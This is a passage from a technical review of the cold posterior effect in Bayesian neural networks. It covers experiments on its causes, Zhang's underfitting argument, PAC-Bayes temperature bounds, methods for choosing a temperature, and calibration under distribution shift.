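Clean labels, data augmentation, Gaussian priors and poor approximations each explain some cases of the cold posterior effect but not others. Noci and colleagues responded by varying three of the suspected causes separately. Zhang and colleagues looked for a condition that every case must share and found that the posterior at $T=1$ underfits the training data.

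### Varying one cause at a time

In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues used Wenzel and colleagues' sampler and a ResNet-20 with a standard Gaussian prior. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, at six temperatures from 0.001 to 1. They measured the effect by dividing the test log-loss at the best temperature by the test log-loss at $T=1$, so a ratio of 1 means that cooling did not help.

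Without augmentation, $T=1$ was close to the best temperature on both full data sets. Both data sets are curated, so ordinary curation alone did not produce the effect. Noci and colleagues then varied one factor at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Augment the training images | Effect appears on both data sets |
| Simulate strict curation of the training set only | No effect |
| Simulate strict curation of the training and test sets | Effect appears |
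| Train on smaller random samples of SVHN | Effect appears and grows as the sample shrinks |

To simulate curation, they trained a classifier on part of the data and drew several labels from its predicted probabilities for each remaining image. They kept an image only if all the labels agreed. As in Aitchison's own simulations, cooling helped only when the test images had passed the same filter. Real curators usually tolerate some disagreement, so requiring full agreement should exaggerate the effect of curation.

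Noci and colleagues tested the prior by varying the sample size, since the prior has more influence when there are fewer images. They reduced the SVHN sample from 32,768 images to 4,096 and kept the number of gradient steps the same. They tempered the whole posterior, so changing the temperature did not alter the balance between prior and likelihood. Cooling helped more on the smaller samples, which they took as a strong indication that the prior is at fault.

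However, a likelihood that is too weak can produce the same pattern. In Zhang's example of linear regression with an exact posterior, the likelihood assumes too much noise, and cooling helps much more with 5 observations than with 50. The sampling experiment therefore shows that the effect is worse when data are scarce, but not that the prior causes it.

Noci and colleagues also tested cooling on a small artificial problem. They used a network with one hidden layer to classify points drawn from two overlapping clusters, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) with variance 1 in each coordinate. The best possible boundary is a straight line, which misclassifies about 8% of points. Cooling helped here too, especially with few points, although the labels were noisy and the data were neither augmented nor curated.

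The cold posterior effect therefore requires neither augmentation nor clean labels. Adlam and colleagues produced it in Gaussian process regression with exact inference by misstating only the noise level, so it doesn't require a bad prior or approximation errors either. Noci and colleagues conclude that cold posteriors in practice probably have several causes and no simple fix. They also acknowledge that a bad prior could contribute to the effect they attribute to augmentation, because nobody knows what a good prior for these networks would be.

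### The slope of the test loss

Zhang's analysis applies to likelihood tempering, whatever the cause of the effect. It also appears in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* (2024), which Zhang wrote with Wu, Ortega and Masegosa. Write $\beta=1/T$, and let $B(\beta)$ be the expected log-loss of the posterior predictive on a new example:

$$B(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log\mathbb{E}_\beta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big].$$

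For any function $f(\theta)$, the derivative of $\mathbb{E}_\beta[f]$ with respect to $\beta$ is $-\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(f,L)$, where $L$ is the training loss. Writing $p$ for $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, we therefore have

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\big(-\log\mathbb{E}_\beta[p]\big)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(p,L)}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[p]}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[p\,L]}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[p]}-\mathbb{E}_\beta[L].$$

Updating the posterior with the example $(x,y)$ multiplies its density by $p$ and renormalises. The first term on the right is therefore the expected training loss after that update, still measured on the old training set. Averaging over new examples gives

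$$B'(\beta)=\big(\text{average training loss after one more example}\big)-\big(\text{training loss now}\big).$$

Slight cooling from $T=1$ thus improves predictions exactly when one more labelled example would, on average, improve the fit to the examples already seen.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads has a flat prior and the coin has landed heads once. At temperature $T$, the predicted probability of heads is $(1+\beta)/(2+\beta)$, where $\beta = 1/T$. At $T=1$, this probability is 2/3 and the expected training loss is 0.5.

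| True probability of heads | Average training loss after one more toss | Slope of test loss at T = 1 | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.083 | Infinite (ignore the toss) |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.033 | 2 |
| 0.667 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.383 | −0.117 | 1/8 |

If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, another toss will probably also land heads and shift the posterior towards values that fit the first toss better. Cooling shifts the posterior in the same direction without another toss.

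Cooling the likelihood never raises the expected training loss. If it also lowers the test loss, a slightly colder posterior does better than the ordinary posterior on both training and test data. Zhang says a posterior underfits if another distribution does better on both, so a gain from cooling near $T=1$ implies that the ordinary posterior underfits. If the ordinary posterior already fitted the training data as well as any parameter setting could, training on another example could not improve that fit, and cooling would not help.

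Cooling improves the fit to the training data in any case that matters, so every local gain from cooling counts as underfitting under this definition. The argument therefore does not identify a cause, but it does rule out explanations in which likelihood tempering works by stopping a network from fitting its training data too closely.

In Zhang's experiments, changes to the prior, the likelihood and the network size affected the benefit of cooling through how well the model fit the training data. A small convolutional network for MNIST had a high training loss at $T=1$ when the prior's standard deviation was only 0.0005, and cooling helped considerably. Cooling helped less when Zhang raised the standard deviation to 1, used a larger network, or doubled the output scores before the softmax, which makes the predictions more confident. The narrow prior was an extreme choice, so these runs illustrate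 the mechanism but are weaker evidence of how much it matters in ordinary networks.

Another test augmented the training images by rearranging their pixels in a fixed way, which adds no useful information about the real images. Cooling raised the average test loss of individual sampled networks under this augmentation, whereas it lowered that loss under standard augmentation.

### Cold posteriors and simpler functions

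Cold posteriors sharpen the prior too, so the argument must replace $L$ with the posterior energy $U$, which includes the negative log prior. The derivation is otherwise the same, and it shows that slight cooling helps when one more example would, on average, lower $U$. A cold posterior can therefore predict better without fitting the training data better. Zhang accepts that a gain from this kind of cooling does not by itself prove underfitting.

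In the two-cluster problem with 32 training points, the decision boundary was simpler at $T=0.01$ than at $T=1$, and Noci and colleagues asked whether Gaussian priors give too much weight to complicated functions. Closer fitting alone would not usually simplify a boundary, but their cold posterior also reduced the prior's standard deviation to a tenth of its original value. This penalised large weights more heavily, which may explain the simpler boundary.

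The same distinction may reconcile two findings about network size. Wenzel and colleagues, who tempered both the prior and the likelihood, found that larger networks needed lower temperatures. Zhang, who tempered only the likelihood, found a weaker effect in larger networks.

Zhang's definition also depends only on the slope of the test loss at $T=1$. If the loss rose slightly as cooling began and then fell well below its starting value, most researchers would call that a cold posterior effect, but the definition would exclude it.

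### Wrong models that need a higher temperature

Misspecification does not determine whether cooling or warming will help. Suppose someone enters every observation four times by mistake, and the model treats the copies as independent. The posterior will be far too confident, and warming the likelihood to $T=4$ corrects it exactly, because four identical factors, each raised to the power 1/4, multiply to a single copy of the original factor. Zhang's linear regressions needed cooling or warming depending on whether the assumed noise level was too high or too low, as in Adlam and colleagues' simulation.

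Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted models that assumed equal noise in all observations to data that were noisier in some places than in others. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior moved towards worse and more complicated models. Raising the temperature counteracted this by giving the data less weight.

Their method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order. For each candidate temperature, it computes the posterior from the observations so far and measures how well parameters drawn from it predict the next observation. It then selects the temperature with the lowest total loss. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, note that SafeBayes predicts with an average of the posteriors from successive stages instead of the standard posterior. They also note that the analysis of SafeBayes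 covers only temperatures above 1, so it does not directly support cold posteriors.

The two literatures still concern the same operation. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* groups cold posteriors with SafeBayes and what statisticians call generalised or fractional Bayesian inference. But the models are wrong in different ways. Grünwald and van Ommen's posteriors overfit the data, while the neural-network posteriors that benefit from likelihood cooling underfit it.

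### Optimal on average, but not for one task

*Why Cold Posteriors? On the Suboptimal Generalization of Optimal Bayes Estimates* (2020), by Zeno, Golan and colleagues, argues that cooling can also help on a particular task when nothing is wrong with the model. $T=1$ is guaranteed to be optimal only on average over tasks drawn from the prior, but a benchmark such as CIFAR-10 is one fixed task. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* also notes that this guarantee holds only on average.

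Take the coin again, but now average over both possible results of the training toss. If $q$ is the true probability of heads, the expected test loss is

$$\log(2+\beta)-\big[q^2+(1-q)^2\big]\log(1+\beta).$$

| Coins | Test loss at T = 1 | Test loss at T = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| One coin with q = 0.9 | 0.530 | 0.471 |
| All coins, with q drawn from the flat prior | 0.637 | 0.704 |

The first coin could easily have come from the flat prior, yet its best temperature is about 0.28. Cooling helps for any coin with a probability of heads above about 0.79 or below 0.21. A temperature above 1 is better for the rest, which make up 58% of coins under the prior. But no single temperature beats $T=1$ on average.

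A cold posterior effect on one benchmark is only weak evidence against the prior. The same effect on many unrelated benchmarks would be stronger evidence, because warming should sometimes help on tasks drawn from the prior. If cooling helps on almost all the benchmarks, the prior is probably a poor description of the tasks researchers study.

The choice of networks may add to the bias, because researchers developed common architectures and training methods by testing single trained networks. In *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, Yao questions whether designs tuned for MAP estimates also suit full posteriors. Noci and colleagues similarly suggest that tempering may help because it makes Bayesian networks behave more like ordinary ones.

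### Whether a cooled posterior is still Bayesian

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* claims that tempering only replaces one model with another, which would make a cold posterior an ordinary posterior. Wenzel and colleagues rejected this claim because the tempered likelihood needs a normalising constant that depends on the parameters.

That constant, for training image $i$, is

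$$c_i(\theta)=\sum_y p(y\mid x_i,\theta)^{1/T}.$$

Wenzel and colleagues show that a properly normalised likelihood adds $\sum_i\log c_i(\theta)$ to the posterior energy. The result is the posterior of a different model, not the tempered posterior. Zhang removes the discrepancy by keeping the constant and moving it into the prior:

$$p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{1/T}=\underbrace{\Big[p(\theta)\prod_i c_i(\theta)\Big]}_{\text{new prior, up to a constant}}\;\underbrace{\prod_i\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{1/T}}{c_i(\theta)}}_{\text{new likelihood}}.$$

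Zhang credits Zeno and colleagues with this result for classification and extends it to other models. The new prior, like the Dirichlet term in Kapoor and colleagues' model, depends on the training images but not their labels. This is consistent with Bayes' rule because a classifier models only the distribution of the labels given the images.

The earlier two-class example, in which two parameter settings give the correct label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, splits as follows at $T=1/2$.

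| Factor | First setting | Second setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New likelihood | 0.941 | 0.5 | 1.88 |
| Factor added to the prior | 0.68 | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| Product: the tempered likelihood | 0.64 | 0.25 | 2.56 |

The new prior supplies the factor of 1.36 that the normalised likelihood lacks. It gives more weight to settings that make confident predictions, whether or not those predictions are right, so it would favour the first setting by the same factor if the other label were correct.

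In regression with a fixed noise variance $\sigma^2$, the original claim is correct. Raising the Gaussian likelihood to the power $1/T$ and normalising it gives a Gaussian with variance $T\sigma^2$. (Zhang's text mistakenly gives $T^2\sigma^2$.) The normalising constant does not depend on the parameters, so the prior stays the same. If the model also learns $\sigma^2$, the constant depends on it, and cooling produces a prior that favours low noise.

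Wenzel and colleagues had rejected another repair, which assigns the missing probability to an outcome that cannot occur. When $1/T$ is a whole number, Aitchison's curation model treats it as the number of labellers and gives the missing probability a plausible meaning, the chance that the labellers disagree and the curator discards the image. Zhang's version needs no extra outcome and no assumption about curation.

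Zhang's identity shows that a tempered posterior can be written as a Bayesian posterior, but it does not make the usual predictions Bayesian. Under the new model, the first setting should give its most probable label a probability of 0.94 on a similar test image. In practice, researchers temper the posterior but still average the original probabilities, which would be 0.8 for this setting. Zhang's definition of test loss also uses the original probabilities. The guarantee for Bayesian prediction therefore does not apply to these predictions, even if the new prior and likelihood are correct.

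It is also doubtful that anyone would choose the new prior independently. This prior rewards confidence on the training images specifically, so adding an unlabelled image to the training set changes it. Zhang argues that if cooling improves predictions, the new prior and likelihood are better specified than the old ones. The improvement shows that the new combination predicts better, but not that either part describes the data correctly.

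### Temperature in PAC-Bayes bounds

Pitas and Arbel reject the idea that temperature simply corrects a wrong prior or likelihood. They argue that Bayesian theory mainly guarantees that the posterior converges to the right parameters as data accumulate, whereas researchers judge the posterior by test performance on a finite data set. PAC-Bayes bounds address test performance directly, and some contain an adjustable temperature.

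Let $G(q)$ be the average test log-loss of a single network drawn from a distribution $q$. For any fixed $T$, a bound that Pitas and Arbel take from Alquier and colleagues (2016) states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets,

$$G(q)\;\le\;\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_q[L]+\frac Tn\Big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log\frac1\delta+\Psi(T)\Big].$$

The term $\Psi(T)$ accounts for how much the average loss on a random training set can differ from the true expected loss. Because it does not depend on $q$, minimising the right-hand side over $q$ gives likelihood tempering at temperature $T$. Setting $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, but nothing in the bound makes this the best choice.

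A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that each network's loss on a random example has standard deviation $s$, and that averages over $n$ examples are approximately Gaussian. Then $\Psi(T)=ns^2/(2T^2)$. If $K$ stands for $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log(1/\delta)$, the part of the bound that depends on $T$ for a fixed $q$ is

$$\frac{TK}{n}+\frac{s^2}{2T},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad T=s\sqrt{\frac{n}{2K}}.$$

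With 50,000 examples and $s=0.5$, the best temperature is 2 when $K$ is about 1,560, 1 when $K$ is 6,250 and 0.5 when $K$ is 25,000. So the best temperature is lower when the distribution is further from the prior. In practice, $q$ also changes with the temperature, which makes the best value harder to find.

Pitas and Arbel tested a related bound for classification error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. They centred both the prior and the approximate posterior on a network they had already trained, and computed the bound from separate validation data. On all four data sets, the bound and the test error both fell as the temperature fell. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports a similar match for test log-loss. Its plot rescales both the bound and the loss, so it is evidence that they change similarly with temperature, but not that the bound estimates the loss accurately.

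These bounds apply to the average loss of individual networks, which is never lower than the loss of their averaged prediction. In the coin example, with a correct flat prior and one observed head, the averaged prediction is best at $T=1$. But the expected loss of a single value drawn from the posterior is lowest at about $T=0.70$, because cooling removes variation that averaging would have cancelled. Minimising a bound on individual losses can therefore lead to cooling even when the Bayesian model is exactly right.

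### Same model, same temperature, different errors

Pitas and Arbel derived another bound, for a network approximated by a linear function of its weights, to show that more than the prior and likelihood matters. The bound contains the variances of the prior and the likelihood, the distance between the trained weights and the prior mean, and the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. Changing $T$ affects the bound differently from rescaling either variance.

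The derivation covers only temperatures above $2n\sigma_x^2v$, which can rule out cold posteriors. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $v$ is the prior variance, and $\sigma_x^2$ measures how much the network's gradients vary within groups of similar inputs. With 50,000 examples and $v=0.1$, for instance, the derivation covers $T=0.01$ only if $\sigma_x^2$ is below $10^{-6}$.

They also ran an experiment. For each of the four data sets, they found ten MAP estimates with similar training and test errors. Around each one, they built a Laplace approximation with the same variance for every weight,

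$$\Big(\frac{h}{Td}+\frac1v\Big)^{-1},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $h$ is the total curvature. They kept the prior variance at 0.1 and compared the ten approximations at the same temperature. At some temperatures their test errors differed considerably. The differences nearly vanished at very low temperatures, where each approximation reduces to its MAP estimate, and at very high ones, where all of them guess.

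Curvature can produce such differences. Take $T=1$ and $v=0.1$, and suppose the average curvature per weight, $h/d$, is 10 at one MAP estimate and 1,000 at another. The variances are then 0.05 and 0.00099. In a quadratic approximation, sampling from these distributions raises the training loss by 0.25 per weight at the first estimate and 0.495 at the second. Limiting the increase to 0.25 at the second estimate would require a lower temperature.

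All ten approximations used the same data, prior and likelihood, so label noise cannot explain why they differed, and all ten approximated the same exact posterior at each temperature. The experiment shows that the best temperature depends on the approximation. It does not show whether the exact posterior would need cooling for any reason other than a wrong prior or likelihood. Nor does it contradict Zhang's identity, which concerns the exact tempered posterior.

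Pitas and Arbel's results with a more detailed Laplace approximation also depended on how performance was measured. Without augmentation, the coldest temperatures almost always gave the best accuracy. The temperature with the best log-loss was below, at or above 1, depending on the data set. They conclude that some temperature tuning may be unavoidable, because a value that suits one trained network may not suit another trained on the same data.

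## Choosing a temperature and trusting the uncertainty

Theory does not supply a temperature for a given network, so practitioners usually try several and keep the one that scores best on validation data (labelled examples held out from training). At $T=1$, the posterior's spread describes the uncertainty that remains given the prior and the training data, but after tuning it also depends on how well the network predicted the validation examples.

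### What a tuned spread measures

Suppose we estimate an unknown mean from 50 observations with noise variance 1, using a flat prior. At temperature $T$ the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the sample average, with variance $T/50$. The table gives the probability that the posterior's central 95% interval contains the true mean, and the expected increase in log-loss for a new observation compared with $T=1$.

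| T | Probability that the interval contains the mean | Extra log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.00080 |
| 1 | 95% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.00008 |
| 0.01 | 16% | 0.00010 |

At $T=0.01$ the posterior for the mean is far too narrow, but the predictions are almost as good as at $T=1$. Most of the uncertainty about a new observation comes from its own noise, which has variance 1. Uncertainty about the mean adds only 0.02 to that variance at $T=1$.

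Even with unlimited validation data, tuning the temperature would not select $T=1$. If the sample average misses the true mean by $\delta$, the log-loss on new data is lowest when the posterior variance equals $\delta^2$, so the best temperature is $50\,\delta^2$. Over many training sets, the best temperature averages 1, but it is below 1 for 68% of them and below 0.1 for 25%, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

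The standard deviation of the tuned posterior is then exactly $|\delta|$, the size of the error in this particular estimate. That is useful to know, but it is not the uncertainty that the training data justify. A network has many parameters but only one temperature, so tuning can at best match the typical error on inputs like those in the validation set.

### One temperature for predictions, another for parameters

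The problem gets worse if the model's noise variance is wrong. Suppose the true value is 0.5 but the model uses 1. The sample average then has a variance of 0.5/50, so the 95% interval for the mean is correct at $T=0.5$. But the model's variance for a new observation is $1+T/50$, which is too large at any temperature. Test log-loss is therefore best as $T$ goes to zero, as if we knew the mean exactly.

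If the real noise variance is 1.5, the interval is correct at $T=1.5$, but the best temperature for prediction is about 26. In both cases, tuning the temperature for log-loss distorts the uncertainty about the mean to compensate for an error in the assumed noise variance. Adlam and colleagues' explanation of the cold posterior effect involves the same kind of error, a likelihood that assumes too much label noise. If they are right, a temperature tuned on test score may remove real epistemic uncertainty along with the excess noise.

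One remedy is to temper both the posterior and the likelihood used for prediction. If the real noise variance is 0.5, setting $T=0.5$ in both corrects both the interval and the predictions. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, credit this "twice-tempered" prediction to Wu and Martin (2021). They add that tempering the posterior alone cannot fix the calibration of a wrong model once the posterior has concentrated.

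*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* compares the two kinds of prediction for neural networks. Tempering both parts generally gave better log-loss on three small regression data sets and on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

Another option is to choose the temperature for a stated purpose. Generalised Bayesian inference multiplies a loss, such as the negative log-likelihood, by a learning rate, which here equals $1/T$. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, split the data into a training part and a calibration part, and score each learning rate in one of two ways:

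- For prediction, they compute the posterior predictive probability of each calibration point separately and multiply the results.
- For parameter estimation, they compute the probability that one parameter setting gives to all the calibration points together, and average it over the posterior. With many calibration points, this score is high if the posterior has a high density at the best-fitting parameters.

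In the example with a real noise variance of 0.5, the prediction score leads to a temperature near zero. The estimation score leads to $50\,\delta^2$, which averages 0.5 over training sets.

Lee and colleagues also put a prior on the learning rate, so their method gives a distribution over temperatures instead of a single value. The method needs posterior samples at every learning rate on a grid, so it does not save computation. Their theory for the estimation score assumes a unique best-fitting parameter setting, which a neural network does not have.

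### Finding the temperature with less sampling

A grid search over temperatures is slow because every temperature needs its own posterior samples. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* reports 327 minutes per posterior, or about 54 hours for ten temperatures. Its method finds a temperature in 35 minutes, and then only one posterior needs to be sampled.

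The method raises the likelihood to the power $1/T$, renormalises it, and uses SGD to find the network parameters and temperature that together maximise it. Training stops when the likelihood of a validation set no longer improves. In regression, the renormalised likelihood is Gaussian with $T$ times the assumed noise variance, so for given network outputs the best $T$ is the average squared training error divided by the assumed variance.

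In classification, the renormalised likelihood divides the output scores by $T$, so dividing both $T$ and the last layer's weights and biases by ten leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The likelihood alone therefore cannot determine $T$, and the value found depends on how the optimisation starts and when it stops. The paper gives theoretical support only for Gaussian linear regression and acknowledges that poor optimisation can produce a poor temperature.

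In practice the method did about as well as the grid. The table shows squared error (multiplied by 1,000) for the regression data and accuracy for the images, averaged over five runs.

| Data | Single SGD network | T = 1 | Likelihood-based T | Best T on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 106 | 75 | 82 | 76 |
| Energy | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Naval | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| MNIST | 99.05% | 99.28% | 99.38% | 99.32% |
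| CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 91.9% | 88.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit of cooling again appears with data augmentation. Cooling also helps slightly without augmentation, whereas Izmailov and colleagues found that it hurt in a similar setup.

To choose the learning rate without held-out data, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed taking the smallest learning rate, and so the highest temperature, that passes a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Le (2026) proves in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that this rule fails in Gaussian linear regression with a flat prior and known noise. The check draws parameters from the tempered posterior, simulates data from them and computes the log-likelihood of the simulated data under the same parameters.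 The simulated residuals are pure noise whatever the parameters were, so their distribution does not depend on the temperature. The check evaluates the real data at the posterior mean, which tempering does not move, so it gives the same result at every temperature.

If the noise variance is also unknown and has a standard uninformative prior, the result of the check does vary with temperature but not with the data, so the rule's choice is fixed before any data are collected. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, the rule selected $T=10$, the highest temperature available. Its 90% prediction intervals contained 97–99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection or from $T=1$, whose coverage stayed close to 90%. The proofs do not cover neural networks or informative priors, but Gaussian regression is about the easiest case for such a rule.

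### When the temperature stops mattering

In the example with 50 observations, changing the temperature hardly affected the predictions. McLatchie and colleagues prove that this happens in a wide class of models, even when the model is wrong. For any fixed range of temperatures that excludes zero and infinity, the predictions at every temperature approach those of the single best-fitting parameter setting as the sample grows.

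The best temperature is also hard to define, because many values predict equally well. When McLatchie and colleagues chose the temperature by cross-validation in small samples, they usually ended up at one of the two extremes, predicting either from the prior alone or from the single best-fitting setting. Relying on the best-fitting setting can be dangerous. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, five tosses will all land tails about 1% of the time, and the best-fitting probability of heads will then be zero. In McLatchie and colleagues' coin-toss simulations, the temperature still made a difference for some data sets of 100 tosses.

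What counts as a large sample depends on the number of parameters. In linear regression with $d$ parameters, $n$ observations, noise variance 1 and a flat prior, uncertainty about the parameters adds about $d/n$ to the predictive variance at a typical input. If the model is correct, cooling from $T=1$ almost to zero raises the expected log-loss by

$$\frac12\Big[\frac dn-\log\Big(1+\frac dn\Big)\Big].$$

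With 50 observations, this is 0.0001 for one parameter and 0.047 for 25 parameters.

The theorem requires that small changes to the best-fitting parameters cause only small changes in the predictions, and that the posterior concentrate around those parameters as data accumulate. A network with more parameters than data points generally fails the second condition because some combinations of its weights stay uncertain, as the difference between the weights does in the two-weight model.

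McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions of their theorem, yet they present the result as a more general form of the cold posterior effect. That reading is doubtful, because the effect is an improvement over $T=1$, and under their theorem predictions at $T=1$ and at colder temperatures are equal. The result is closer to the flat part of Wenzel and colleagues' ResNet-20 curves, below a temperature of about 0.1, than to the improvement as the temperature falls to that point.

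Watanabe's theory of singular models, which include neural networks, leaves room for a larger effect. As *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* explains, the average test loss exceeds the lowest loss any parameter setting could achieve by approximately

$$\frac1n\big[T(\lambda-\nu)+\nu\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $\nu$ is a second constant of the model, the singular fluctuation, which can itself change with $T$. In a correct regular model both equal $d/2$, so $T$ cancels and the excess is $d/(2n)$ at every temperature. In a network the two may differ, and temperature then matters even to leading order. If $\nu$ stayed fixed, cooling would help when $\lambda$ is larger than $\nu$ and hurt when it is smaller. The formula assumes a large sample, however. Among singular models, researchers know $\lambda$ only for a few simple ones, and they do not know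 $\nu$ or how it changes with $T$, even when the model is correct.

### Accuracy against calibration

Even on familiar inputs, the best temperature depends on how performance is measured. Pitas and Arbel asked whether any temperature could improve calibration without lowering accuracy. In their experiments with Laplace approximations on four image data sets, some randomness in the weights reduced the calibration error. But on every data set except Fashion-MNIST, the temperatures that improved calibration also reduced accuracy. The results were similar with augmented CIFAR images. Pitas and Arbel recommend showing the whole trade-off curve instead of a single best temperature.

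Their approximation may be partly responsible. It treats the network as linear in its weights near the trained solution, but they use the sampled weights in the full network, which can behave differently. The HMC networks of Izmailov and colleagues had higher accuracy and lower calibration error on CIFAR-10 than a single SGD network, so averaging can improve both.

Those HMC networks were still somewhat underconfident at $T=1$, and deep ensembles, which average separately trained networks, were better calibrated. Other studies differ on whether to lower or raise the temperature. Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling reduced the calibration error, while, according to *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Fortuin and colleagues' experiments tended to favour warmer temperatures.

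People who only want better calibrated probabilities can use a simpler method called temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's output scores by a number chosen on validation data. This keeps the classes in the same order, so it cannot change the accuracy of a single network. Unlike posterior tempering, temperature scaling does not involve a distribution over parameters.

### Corrupted images and deep ensembles

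A good score on ordinary test images does not guarantee good predictions on corrupted ones. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They ran all the Bayesian methods at $T=1$ and used no data augmentation.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
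| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Basic stochastic-gradient MCMC | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Wenzel and colleagues' sampler | 87.5% | 73.4% |

HMC went from first place to last, and under strong corruption even a single SGD network did better. Following the exact posterior more closely seems to have made predictions more fragile. Adding momentum and a cyclical step size to the basic stochastic-gradient sampler brought its predictions closer to HMC's but lowered its accuracy on corrupted images from 78.8% to 76.4%.

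Deep ensembles are a strong competitor, although calling them non-Bayesian exaggerates the contrast. On clean images, the average total variation distance from HMC's predicted probabilities (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap) was 0.115 for the ensemble, 0.110 for basic stochastic-gradient MCMC and 0.136 for mean-field variational inference.

The basic sampler beat the ensemble on both clean and corrupted images. One chain took 10,000 passes through the training data, compared with about 25,000 for 50 networks trained for 500 passes each. But the chain saved 900 networks, so each prediction takes far more computation unless one discards most of them.

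These results compare ensembles with posteriors at $T=1$. There is less evidence on cold posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues compared theirs with a single SGD network, not an ensemble. On film reviews, HMC beat a deep ensemble on accuracy, log-loss and calibration without cooling. However, Izmailov and colleagues report that cooling the HMC posterior made it significantly more robust to noise on corrupted images.

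### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The two-weight model shows that cooling can help on damaged inputs but not on familiar ones, or the reverse. In the earlier case, where ten observations of the sum average 2, the prediction for the familiar input (1, 1) has a mean of 1.905 and a variance of 0.095. If the true sum is 2, choosing the temperature on validation data of this kind gives a cold posterior with $T=0.095$.

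The prediction for the unfamiliar input (1, −1) depends on the difference between the weights. This difference has a posterior mean of 0 and a variance of 2, the same as in the prior. Weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same sum, so they fit the training and validation data equally well. But the best temperature for the unfamiliar input depends on which pair is true.

| True weights | Best T at (1, −1) | Log-loss at T = 0.095 | Log-loss at T = 1 |
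|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 3.11 | 2.30 |

If the true difference is zero, uncertainty about it only adds noise to the predictions, and cooling removes that noise. Something similar may happen when corruption disturbs image features that did not vary during training and do not affect the correct label. An exact posterior gives the corresponding weights a wide range of values, whereas ordinary training with weight decay pushes them towards zero. If the features do affect the label, the same cooling produces confident mistakes. Mean-field inference further complicates the choice of temperature because it already understates the variance in such directions.

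The form of tempering also matters, because likelihood tempering would leave the variance of the difference at 2. This form can therefore sharpen predictions for familiar inputs without reducing uncertainty about unfamiliar ones, at least in this linear model.

The temperature may matter less for recognising unfamiliar inputs than for predicting labels. In the linear model, a cold posterior multiplies the parameter variance by the same factor for every input, so unfamiliar inputs remain more uncertain than familiar ones. This may be one reason Fortuin and colleagues found no general trend in the best temperature for detecting unfamiliar data. In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, HMC at $T=1$ separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for a deep ensemble and 0.991 for a specialised detector.

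Temperature scaling also becomes less reliable when the inputs change. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice science questions from the OBQA benchmark, then tested it on other subjects. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that modify them. The table shows calibration error in percentage points for ordinary fine-tuning, the same approach with temperature scaling, and their own method, which learns a distribution over the small matrices.

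| Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With temperature scaling | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 16.4 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
| Law | 35.2 | 22.7 | 16.5 |
| Health | 34.2 | 17.4 | 12.9 |

Scaling helped on every subject, but the remaining error was two to three times as large on the new subjects as on OBQA. Lin and colleagues explain that a fixed rescaling no longer fits when the questions change. The scaled model answered 78% of the OBQA questions correctly but only 37% to 48% of the questions in the new subjects, so a correction that suited OBQA left it much too confident on the new subjects. The Bayesian version had a lower error on three of the four new subjects, but its error also at least roughly doubled on each of them.
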